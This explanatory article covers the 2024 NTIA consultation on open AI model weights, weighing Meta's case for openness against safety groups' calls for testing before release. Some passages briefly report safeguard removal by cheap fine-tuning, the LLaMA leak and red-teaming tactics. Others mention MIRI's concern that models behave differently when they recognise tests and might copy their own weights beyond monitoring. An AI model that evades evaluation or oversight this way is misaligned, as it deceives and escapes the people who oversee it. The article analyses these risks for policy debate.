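# Meta and AI-safety groups on open model weights in the 2024 NTIA consultation

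## What did the US government ask about open model weights in 2024?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public whether developers should release powerful AI models in a form that anyone can download. Meta, the owner of Facebook, already released its Llama models this way and answered that openness makes AI safer and serves American interests. Several organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI asked instead for testing before release and for limits on the most dangerous models. NTIA had to weigh these answers and report to President Joe Biden, which it did in July 2024.

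### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

The dispute is over an AI model's weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, an algorithm works through huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. NTIA (2024) explained when it announced the consultation that anyone who has the finished weights can skip that work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 models at 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of the day.

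The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so users can reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer does not publish the training data and code. There are arrangements in between, such as structured access, under which a developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report from the consultation, lists three consequences of publishing model weights. The first is that anyone can change the model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, takes far less money and skill than building one, and it can teach a model a neglected language or a medical speciality. It can also remove the model's safeguards, and anyone who does this can share the altered copy. Users also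 get round the safeguards of closed models, through cleverly worded requests or fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But the developer of a closed model can screen what users send in, and countermeasures like this do not work reliably once the weights are public.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also loses the ability to see what people do with the model and to stop them. It can ask a hosting site to take the file down, but people who already have a copy can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. Some control remains over the largest models, because they usually need commercial data centres, whose operators can respond to legal demands.

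The last consequence is privacy. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank does not have to send its records to an AI company, but the company also cannot see when someone misuses the model.

NTIA concluded that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed", and much of the later argument depends on this. A developer that publishes a dangerous model has no way to correct the mistake. If it holds the model back instead, it can still publish a year later, though that year's benefits are lost.

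### Llama, from research licence to general release

Meta had already seen how hard it is to restrict access to weights. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers applied for access case by case and accepted a noncommercial licence, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". This structured access lasted about a week, until someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Users soon put copies on the sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak.

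In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called the result "the worst place of all" because the general public still had no proper access, while every malicious actor did. Meta defended its release strategy, and Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that the company would continue with open research.

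In a June 2023 letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's technology subcommittee, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, what risk assessment Meta had done before the release. They acknowledged that open models help outside researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but argued that developers can update and control a centralised model better when people abuse it. They also asked whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model should not be made public.

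Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta went further and published the weights of Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said of the open approach, "we believe it's safer", because outsiders could stress-test the model and find problems fast. Meta's staff and outside teams had tested the conversational versions for safety, and the company attached a policy that ruled out certain uses, along with commercial conditions. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported that any company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a rival language model.

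When the government asked its questions, the model Meta had on the market and had to defend was Llama 2, which it called open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against groups of users or fields of work. "Open-weight" is the safer term for what Meta did. The licence terms also do little for safety, since a developer can hardly enforce them and a criminal will ignore them.

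### The executive order

Those questions came from the White House. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. In section 4.6 he told the Secretary of Commerce to gather views from companies, academics and civil society on models with widely available weights, working through NTIA and consulting the State Department. The Secretary was then to send the president a report with "policy and regulatory recommendations". NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, and it could recommend a rule on model weights but had no power to make one. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

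The order applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. Such a model has had broad training data, generally learns by self-supervision (working out patterns in the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many settings. It also performs highly, or someone could easily modify it to perform highly, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of the danger:

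- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. That clause matters for open weights because users can fine-tune the safeguards away. The minimum size is harder to defend. It excluded the smallest LLaMA, and NTIA later observed that many highly capable open-weight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and that small new models can match large older ones.

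### The request for comment

NTIA announced its request on 21 February 2024, the Federal Register (the government's official journal) published it on 26 February, and comments were due by 27 March. The request, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), groups its questions under nine headings. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a university institute's summary of the Kapoor paper, counts more than 50 questions.

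NTIA asked what "widely available" means, and whether 10,000 recipients would be enough or it would take a million. The definition mattered because LLaMA, which had been limited to a short list of approved users, had leaked to the public. NTIA also asked about the benefits of open weights for competition, research, safety and national security, and about their risks compared with those of closed models and other software. It asked whether any safeguards would hold once the weights were public, and whether there was a way to regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably.

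The NTIA also asked commenters to estimate the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it, and to say how they expected the lag to change. The longer the lag, the more time governments and defenders have to study a dangerous ability in a closed model and use what they learn before everyone has that ability.

The order used a cutoff of 10^26 computing operations in training, which the Secretary of Commerce could adjust, and NTIA asked whether such a number would remain a useful guide to risk. Even if Llama 2's chips had run at their theoretical peak of about 312 trillion operations a second, its 3.3 million chip-hours of training would come to less than 4 × 10^24 operations, under a twenty-fifth of the cutoff. Operations are easy to count, but they measure the work that went into training a model, and fine-tuning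 may greatly change what the model will do while adding very little to the total. NTIA also asked for rules that could cope with the falling cost of fine-tuning.

NTIA's report counts 332 comments, the same number that NTIA (2024) had announced on 5 April. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the figure as 362 and does not explain the difference. It summarises comments from Meta, Google, Microsoft, the Wikimedia Foundation and about two dozen others. Most of these favour openness, as one would expect from a selection made by an advocate of open source, so they are a poor guide to the balance of opinion among all commenters.

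### Marginal risk

On 27 February, a day after the request appeared in the Federal Register, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors published a paper that introduced much of the vocabulary used in the consultation. They complained that people on both sides made claims about the danger of open weights without saying what they were comparing it with. They proposed assessing marginal risk, meaning how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models and existing technology such as web search. One author worked at Meta, and others came from organisations with a stake in open software and models, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI.

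Their method has six steps. The analyst considers, in order, the threat, the risk that exists without open-weight models, the defences that exist without them, the evidence of added risk, the ease of new defences, and the assumptions behind the assessment. Phishing, which means sending emails that trick people into giving up money or passwords, illustrates the method.

In a 2023 paper by Hazell that Kapoor and colleagues assessed, a low-skilled attacker plans an email scam and has a language model write the emails. Scammers without AI write such emails by hand, and cheaply. Email providers scan messages and the senders' network traffic, and operating systems warn people about malicious downloads, whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Compared with having no AI, a model saves labour, so scammers can send more emails and tailor them better to each victim. Only the extra emails that get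 past the filters and fool somebody add to the harm.

In their letter, the two senators reported a small test comparing LLaMA with ChatGPT, a closed model. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a fake son begs for money, and LLaMA wrote it. The test mixed up openness with safety training, because LLaMA was a plain research model and ChatGPT was a finished product with rules about what it would write. Llama 2's conversational versions did have safety training, though a determined user could remove it. Refusals don't reliably prevent misuse in any case. The senators acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT for phishing campaigns too, and a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice reads the same whether an accountant or a fraudster asks for it. The developer of a closed model still has a chance to notice an account that generates thousands of such reminders and shut it down, which nobody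 can do to a copy on a private computer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that scammers succeed 1,000 times a month without AI, 1,150 times when only closed models exist, and 1,200 times once an open-weight model is also available. The marginal risk of the open-weight model is 200 scams a month against the first baseline and 50 against the second, so two people who quote those different numbers are not really disagreeing. Real figures were missing. Kapoor and colleagues found that Hazell's paper did not analyse whether open-weight models help attackers get past existing defences, or discuss its own assumptions, such as how cheap scam emails already are to write. That leaves the added risk unproven, but does not show that it is small. NTIA wrote in July that phishing and similar deception might be the most significant of the near-term cyber risks that open weights add.

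Six of the seven misuse studies the paper assessed were incomplete in this way. But the method's results do not always favour openness. The paper rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where open-weight image generators had already done clear harm and good defences were hard to find.

They acknowledged the framework's limits. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle by itself whether to release a model, and it doesn't account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take control. Because they studied only deliberate misuse, the framework doesn't cover the third danger in Biden's order, a model that deceives its overseers. Meta used the idea of marginal risk in its comment a month later, and NTIA adopted a stricter version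 in July.

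## What did Meta argue, and how well does its case hold up?

Meta sent NTIA a 48-page comment in March 2024, with Llama 2 as its main example. Meta argued that open weights make AI safer, that they help people who could never afford to train a model, and that restricting them would weaken American leadership. It also conceded a good deal about what can go wrong after a release.

### The name "open source"

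Meta called its approach "responsible open source". By "open" it meant making a model and its weights publicly available for research and commercial use, provided users accepted a licence and a list of prohibited uses. The Open Source Initiative had already objected that a licence with such limits is not open source. Meta replied that the term has a specific meaning for ordinary software but a less clear one for AI, and that the Initiative was itself still reviewing the question. The Initiative's own letter to NTIA confirmed that it was still working towards an agreed definition. But its objection was to limits on who may use Llama and for what, and the licence can set those limits however open-source AI is eventually defined.

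The name "open source" matters because Meta took much of its evidence from open-source software. Anyone can read a program's source code, find the faulty line and correct it. Weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers mostly find a model's faults by testing what it does. Meta also kept Llama 2's training data private, partly to protect personal information, so outsiders could not check what the model had learned from. The name can also have legal value, because the European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source general-purpose models from some duties, though not those it classes as a systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

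### Does outside scrutiny make a model safer?

Meta's main safety argument was that outsiders find faults that a company's own staff miss. Researchers had found ways to make BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, remember misinformation, and Meta made the chatbot's successor more resistant. Developers who used Llama 2 reported dozens of bugs and possible improvements, which led to changes in the next generation of models. Researchers at the University of Maryland used OPT, a language model Meta released in 2022, to develop watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a text as machine-written.

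Not all of this requires published weights. Meta also cited a study that found ways around the safeguards of both closed models and Llama 2, and it accepted that some adversarial testing requires only the access an ordinary user has. Meta argued that weights allow deeper and more reliable analysis. This is right, but a developer can give weights to selected researchers without publishing them.

Finding a flaw in an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Meta cited Heartbleed, a serious bug in encryption software, as a success for openness, but people running that software could install a corrected version. Meta conceded that the developer of an open-weight model "can't issue patches" in this way. The developer can fix the next model, but anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old one.

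Meta's best reply is that most users are honest and want the fix. It gave them Llama Guard, a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and it could update such tools quickly. It added that criminals who find a flaw in a closed model are unlikely to report it, so the developer has to detect it alone. This is a good case for the safety of products that careful companies build on Llama, but someone who wants harmful output will leave the filter out.

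Meta assessed misuse by marginal risk, using phishing as an example. It argued that a phishing email does harm only when someone acts on it, so stronger login checks do more good than limits on models. This argument is weaker where good defences are lacking. Kapoor and colleagues had found that to be the case for fake sexual images, although Llama 2 could not make them.

### The leak argument

Meta also said that closed models create "an illusion of security", because employees can leak weights and outsiders can steal them. It cited the arrest that month of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. The 2023 leak of LLaMA's weights is a weaker precedent, because Meta had sent them to outside researchers, which is riskier than keeping them inside the company.

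Publishing a model's weights makes them available to criminals for certain, while keeping them closed leaves only a risk that they leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model's weights have a 20% chance of reaching criminals, who would do 100 units of harm with them. The expected harm is then 20 units if the developer keeps the model closed and 100 if it publishes. Secrecy still prevents 80 of the 100 units, and it would prevent none only if a leak were certain.

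Meta replied that when a closed model leaks, only the developer has the information needed to limit the damage, because nobody else has had a chance to study the model. A leak may therefore do more harm than a planned release. Secrecy is still safer if the harm from a leak, multiplied by its probability, is less than the harm from publication. If the chance of a leak is 20%, a leak would have to do more than five times as much harm as publication for publication to be safer. That is hard to believe of most models, since publication puts the weights in many more hands.

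The sum leaves out the benefits of publishing, which might well be worth more than 80 units. So the leak argument reduces the benefits needed to justify publishing, and it gives every developer a reason to test closed models as if they might leak, a conclusion Meta drew itself. Meta also promised to restrict its staff's access to unreleased frontier weights until it had finished testing them, which would be pointless if secrecy were only an illusion.

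Mark Zuckerberg took the argument further in July 2024, in a letter that accompanied the release of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a post by Hasnain that shares the letter's title, quotes his view that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" for America's adversaries. He thought closing models would not keep them from China and would only put the US and its allies at a disadvantage. He may be right about spies, but publication also gives models to criminals, who may be much less able to steal them. If, for example, a foreign state had an 80% chance of stealing a closed model and an ordinary criminal had a 5% chance of getting hold of it, publication would add 20 percentage points to the state's chance and 95 to the criminal's. A spy agency also has good reason not to share what it has stolen.

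Meta's stronger argument, which does not depend on theft, was that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones, so equally capable weights would soon be public whatever any one developer did. If so, holding a model back achieves little. Meta's evidence for this was poor. Llama 2, released in July 2023, beat GPT-3 on many tests, but GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI had already replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4. Zuckerberg conceded in his letter that Llama 2 had been comparable only to an older generation of models.

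Still, the prediction was better than the evidence for it. Zuckerberg could write in the same letter that Llama 3 competed with the most advanced models and led in some areas. But even if an open-weight model is certain to catch up eventually, its lag behind closed models gives defenders time, which neither Zuckerberg nor Meta's comment addressed.

### Innovation

Few developers can afford to train a large model. Meta cited an estimate that next-generation models would each cost more than $1 billion to train within a few years. Published weights set what Meta called a "floor" for competition, because a company can hardly charge much for a model that is no better than a free one. More than 800 applicants had sought Meta's grants for socially useful work with Llama 2. One project, at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, was to match cancer patients with clinical trials. Meta also cited the privacy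 of running a model locally as a benefit. US agencies and contractors were using Llama 2 or proposing to.

This is the best-supported part of Meta's case, although some of the evidence doesn't show what published weights are worth. PyTorch, to which more than 2,400 people had contributed, is software for building models, and a set of 32,000 medical scans from the National Institutes of Health is data. Meta's figure of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in economic growth is for foundation models in general, including closed ones.

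The larger problem is that the benefits came from models that were not very dangerous. The dispute was mostly over future models that might help someone build a weapon, and a hospital that already has Llama 2 may gain little from those. Meta could reply that better models are more useful in medicine, and that nobody knows in advance how capable a model must be to become dangerous, so a rule meant for a few models would discourage the release of many useful ones. That is a serious objection to a badly drawn rule, but it also shows why somebody has to measure what each new model can do.

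### American leadership

NTIA asked which of the risks it was inquiring about were most severe. Meta answered that the "most severe risk" would be for the US to restrict open models while other countries kept investing in theirs.

Meta reasoned that developers around the world build on whatever good model is available, and that this model becomes the standard for later work. If American companies could not publish theirs, people would build on foreign models, which might have censorship built in or be subject to the laws of unfriendly governments. Meta pointed to Falcon 180B from the United Arab Emirates and to models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. As a precedent, it said that confusion over US rules on dealing with Huawei had discouraged American firms from working on 5G standards, which Meta thought had helped Huawei dominate the market. Its other precedent was encryption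 in early web browsers, where the government limited exports and then had to undo many of the limits.

The precedents give reason to be wary of broad or unclear rules, but less reason to oppose a narrow one, such as a requirement to test the few most capable models before publishing them. That requirement would not have covered models like Llama 2.

### What Meta conceded and what it asked for

Meta thought developers should not publish every model. It had held back Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sounds, because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. Meta released a demonstration and a research paper to the public but shared the model with only a small group of researchers. It had also held back a model that decodes images from brain activity. Meta said it might be appropriate to release some highly advanced models only to researchers at first, which is a form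 of structured access.

Meta knew of no way to regain control of published weights that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome, and it accepted that a skilled developer could remove a model's safeguards. It therefore relied on testing models for dangerous abilities before publishing their weights. More than 350 people had red-teamed Llama 2, attacking it as a hostile user would. They tried to get help with crimes such as human trafficking, for example by misspelling words or drawing out a conversation. Meta also ran separate tests of whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. These capability tests matter more for an open release than tests of what the model refuses to do, because users can fine-tune the refusals away.

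Meta also mentioned that more than 2,500 hackers had tested Llama 2 and rival models at the DEF CON convention in August 2023. Llama 2's weights had already been public for weeks, so anything the hackers found could improve only later models.

If nobody can reverse a release, it matters a great deal how good the tests are and who judges the results. Meta judged the results itself and decided case by case, arguing that fixed procedures soon go out of date. It named no test result that would stop a release.

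Its requests to the government were these:

- place as few restrictions as possible on open models, and concentrate on the responsible development of all models, open and closed;
- have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop common ways to measure risk, and fund the new US AI Safety Institute properly;
- support federal legislation based on those standards, so that rules do not differ from state to state;
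- make no particular test or benchmark compulsory until experts agree on how to measure the risks;
- do not use computing power as a measure of risk, because a small fine-tuned model could be dangerous at far below the executive order's cutoff;
- protect American companies from foreign governments that demand access to their models' weights and other artefacts.

Most of these are sensible individually, but together they would have left no compulsory outside check on an irreversible decision until the standards were ready, and Meta gave no date for that. Meta argued that a premature test might be unreliable and soon obsolete. That may be right, but Meta also objected that a computing-power cutoff misses dangerous small models, which is a reason to test more models.

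### What Meta has released since

Zuckerberg predicted in the July 2024 letter that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year, but they were not. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its commitment to open weights had "blurred". Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched a new family of models with Muse Spark and kept the weights private.

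Meta changed course again in August. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported that Meta had published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, under Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence without Llama's restrictions on who may use the model. The same day, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models". In September, according to Constantin, the company released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time, but had not decided whether to publish the weights.

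On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This one has Meta's own licence, with some commercial limits. It was not Meta's best model either. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that, by Meta's own account, it was less capable than Muse Wonder, released three days earlier without published weights.

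So Meta now publishes good models but keeps its best ones private, at least for a time. This is consistent with its 2024 comment, in which Meta said that publishing an expensive model might not make business sense. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that openness makes models safer, because if that were true, the strongest models would most need outside scrutiny.

Meta's checks have become more definite. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said the model had met the release thresholds in its risk framework. The company's independent directors can now approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. This partly answers the complaint that Meta judged itself case by case, but Meta still chooses the tests, and it published the weights before the full evaluation report was ready. The model also runs on two high-end desktop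 computers, which weakens the control that commercial data centres still gave over the largest models in 2024.

Zuckerberg's position on biological and chemical weapons fits badly with Meta's 2024 concession that developers cannot take back what they have already released. In the August essay he wrote that such attacks have been rare and that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", developers should adjust their strategy. That adjustment would affect only later releases. His better suggestion was to control the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, which a government can still do after a model is released.

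### Does the Chinese lead prove Meta right?

By the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model, and Nolan described models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as getting "uncomfortably close" to the best American models. This looks like the outcome Meta warned about in 2024.

Meta warned of what would follow if the US restricted open weights. The US did not restrict them, so the warning remains untested. China took the lead anyway, so freedom to publish was not enough to keep America ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept their best models closed and sold access to them. Meta, the American company most committed to open weights, fell behind and then closed its own leading model for several months. Zuckerberg blamed restrictions on training data and wanted to protect distillation,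 in which one model learns from another's outputs, but neither issue concerns limits on publishing weights.

The Chinese lead supports part of Meta's reasoning. When American companies leave a gap, others fill it, and a ban might have made the gap larger. The lead supports the catching-up argument even more, because a purely American restriction would do little to keep an ability out of circulation once a Chinese developer has published a model that has it. AsiaOne's *Meta's Zuckerberg warns against curbs on Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also opposes restricting Chinese models, and told the Financial Times in July that the US should not block them to gain an edge.

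The argument applies only to models no more capable than the Chinese ones. The strongest American models are still some months ahead, and their weights are private. Zuckerberg called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" to the company or country that holds it. Defenders also benefit from that lead, and they lose it if the developer publishes the weights immediately.

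## What did AI-safety organisations ask for, and on what evidence?

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made the most direct request. The main recommendations in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) were to develop better ways of forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive, and to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The restriction depends on the forecasting, because a government must know about a risk before a release to stop it.

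The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, asked the government to define categories such as "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk", set thresholds, and match precautions to a model's test results, according to the Open Source Initiative. It also feared that overly strict rules would leave the market to a few companies, making the industry less transparent and its risks harder to monitor.

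The Transformative Futures Institute favoured structured access. In a passage NTIA quotes, it said developers could let a wide range of people use a model through a programming interface while blocking dangerous content and continuing to test. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that systems described as "open" offer very different levels of access, each with its own benefits and risks. NTIA cites no comment from the Center for AI Safety, another prominent group, but the Center may still have sent one.

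The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. MIRI (2024) thought a developer should release weights only if confident that this "will not cause significant harm". It believed the models available then were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and saw the value of outside research as a reason to make them more open. But it wanted to set a precedent for later models, which might be able to copy their own weights somewhere nobody could monitor them.

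### Health, security and commercial voices

Some commenters from other fields shared these worries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is about pandemics. The center wanted policy to concentrate on models that could make it substantially easier to bring back a dangerous virus that no longer circulates, or to create a new one. It suggested that the government prepare but not yet impose narrow export controls, which could in principle stop a company from posting weights online.

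RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, told NTIA that structured access could provide many of the benefits of open weights with less risk. It also said that publishing weights helps outsiders find a model's dangerous abilities and lets small companies compete.

Caleb Withers, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, was mainly concerned with rival states. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that countries with weaker models gain most from downloads, and that published American weights get round the limits on selling advanced chips to China. He saw some merit in encouraging the release of models roughly level with China's best, or slightly ahead, and discouraging the release of the most advanced American models.

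OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it had a commercial interest in limits on its open-weight rivals. It told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. This is a good example, but it doesn't show how much the hackers lost, since they could turn to another model. The investment firm a16z, which had its own interests, warned NTIA about AI companies that exaggerate the risks of open models to protect themselves from competition.

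### Who would test, and what would stop a release

MIRI described its test in the most detail. Evaluators, including some from outside the company, would use every feasible enhancement to try to get the model to help with dangerous tasks. MIRI wanted nobody to publish the weights of a model that gave meaningful help. It also wanted a public authority to audit developers. Johns Hopkins wanted the government itself to develop tests for the two pandemic-related abilities, and to consider compulsory limits wherever the risks of open access exceed the benefits.

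Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher who sent his own comment, proposed that developers first offer a model under secured or structured access, and publish its weights only if no substantial harm had emerged after a sufficient time. This trial period would catch common kinds of misuse, but it would be much less likely to reveal the risk of a rare catastrophe, because the few people who might attempt one may not use the model during the trial, or may not get past its safeguards.

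The proposals differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. MIRI would have the developer keep the weights private until it had good reason to be confident the model was safe. Johns Hopkins wanted rules that addressed only the gravest and best-supported concerns, so it would allow open release in most uncertain cases.

MIRI's standard is hard to apply. A model could pass if evaluators had good reason to believe they had drawn out its full abilities, but MIRI also wrote that there was currently no way to know the limits of those abilities. It added that models may learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them, and cited an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Taken strictly, the standard would rule out releasing any model that might be powerful enough to be dangerous. MIRI thought the models of 2024 were probably safe, but no test could have confirmed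 this. MIRI did not say how much confidence would be enough, which a workable rule would need to specify.

The groups also disagreed with the executive order about which models to cover. Johns Hopkins wanted to include biological design tools, AI models that work with genetic sequences or proteins. Evo, one of the most capable, had 7 billion parameters, below the order's minimum size.

MIRI thought the order's cutoff of 10^26 training operations was adequate for the moment but would soon be too high. It cited an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in November 2026 could match a 10^26 model from March 2024 with about 6 × 10^24 operations. Meta had also criticised the cutoff and concluded that the government should not use computation as a measure of risk. MIRI wanted regulators to be able to lower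 the cutoff quickly while researchers worked on direct measures of dangerous abilities.

### Why test before release?

The argument starts with how easily users can remove safeguards. NTIA cites a study which found that removing the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model cost less than $200 and did not harm its performance. A model's refusals during testing are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once anyone can download it.

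Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the developer chose to leave out. Evo's developers had excluded a large group of viruses, including those that infect people, from its training data for safety. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about one class of human viruses. The project was probably benign, because that class is commonly used in gene therapy, but it showed how quickly others could undo the developers' decision. Withers similarly argued that models were poor at sophisticated hacking partly because little of the relevant training data was public, and that a state might have its own. A useful test therefore has to estimate what a model could do after others fine-tune it.

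Publication is also irreversible, and a published model can become more dangerous over time. People keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to other software, and these methods work on copies already in circulation. The developer of a closed model can respond when someone discovers a new ability, but the developer of a published model can't recall the copies. The safety groups therefore wanted models tested for dangerous abilities before publication.

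Finally, models were improving fast, and nobody could reliably predict what the next one could do. Johns Hopkins called the biological abilities of existing open models "a poor proxy" for those of future ones. If the government waited for a clearly dangerous release before setting up a testing system, the system would come too late for that model.

These points make a good case for testing, even if most models turn out to be harmless, because a mistaken release is permanent, while a test requires some money and perhaps a few weeks of delay. They do not show that any particular model should stay closed, which would require evidence that it is dangerous. Meta already tested its models voluntarily, so the safety groups also needed a reason to make testing mandatory. MIRI argued that competition may lead developers to neglect safety, and that the public bears risks it never agreed to. Under a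 voluntary system, the least careful developer can also publish first, and one dangerous release is enough to cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

### Can a safeguard survive fine-tuning?

This argument would be much weaker if safeguards could survive fine-tuning. MIRI described early work on "self-destructing" models, which are trained to be hard to fine-tune for chosen harmful tasks. MIRI called this promising, but the developer has to name the tasks in advance, and the method does nothing about dangerous abilities the model already has. MIRI also mentioned models that would run only on particular hardware. That would help if weights were stolen, but would be little use to a developer who wants everyone to be able to run the model.

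Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data or remove it from the model afterwards. This should work better than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. How much better depends on how hard that knowledge is to find. In Evo's case, the data were available and fine-tuning took little compute compared with the original training. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the relative effectiveness of such safeguards was still poorly understood.

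The extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open may make casual misuse harder. Whether it does more depends on how the model behaves after a determined user fine-tunes it, so a pre-release test should include a serious attempt at such fine-tuning.

### How far behind were open-weight models?

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones limits what any of these rules can achieve. If a developer withholds a dangerous model and someone else publishes an equally capable one eight months later, the restriction has delayed public access to that capability by eight months.

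Several commenters tried to estimate the lag in 2024. They included Unlearn.AI, which develops AI for clinical trials, and Stability AI, which publishes image and language models.

| Commenter | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Benchmark scores of the leading open-weight and closed models | About 1.5 years |
| MIRI | Mixtral 8x7B with GPT-3.5 | About 2 years |
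| Unlearn.AI | People's ratings of open-weight models and their closed counterparts | 6 months to 1 year |
| Stability AI | Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 | About 8 months |
| Stability AI | Falcon 180B with GPT-3.5 | About 10 months |

MIRI and Stability AI both estimated how long open-weight models took to match GPT-3.5. MIRI counted 21 months, which it rounded up, from March 2022, its date for GPT-3.5's release, to December 2023, when Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B. Stability AI counted eight months, from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and most people first encountered GPT-3.5, to Llama 2's release in July 2023. With MIRI's starting date, Llama 2 would have taken 16 months. So before rounding, the estimates differ by 13 months, eight because the groups used different release dates for GPT-3.5 and five because they chose different open-weight models as its equal.

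Benchmarks and human ratings also measure different things. A model may write answers that people like before it can solve a benchmark's hardest problems. Neither result shows when an open model will match a closed one at a specific dangerous task. Unlearn.AI expected longer lags in specialised fields that need scarce data, and some of the most worrying uses may be in such fields.

Stability AI also said the lag was shrinking, from 28 months between GPT-2 and the open-weight GPT-J. That comparison is weak because OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights well before GPT-J appeared. Meta thought no general estimate was possible, since the lag depends on developers' business models and on how users get access. Meta was right that no single number fits every case, but a government can track the lag for one ability at a time.

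Withers thought the lag might grow because training costs were heading past $1 billion, the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, and good training data was becoming scarce. Mistral had already kept its new flagship model closed. He was right about the pressure on companies, and Meta later kept its best models closed too. But by the end of 2026 the strongest closed models were only some months ahead of the best open-weight ones, which came from China. Withers had noted that leading Chinese laboratories used Llama's design and training process to train models of similar performance.

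MIRI also overestimated the lag between closed and open-weight models. It suggested that open-weight models matching the closed models of March 2024 might arrive by early 2026, but Zuckerberg said in July 2024 that Llama 3.1 already competed with the most advanced models. A short lag weakens the case for a long restriction, since others will soon publish something as good. It also gives defenders less time to prepare, so a government that wants to use that time has to start testing closed models as soon as they appear.

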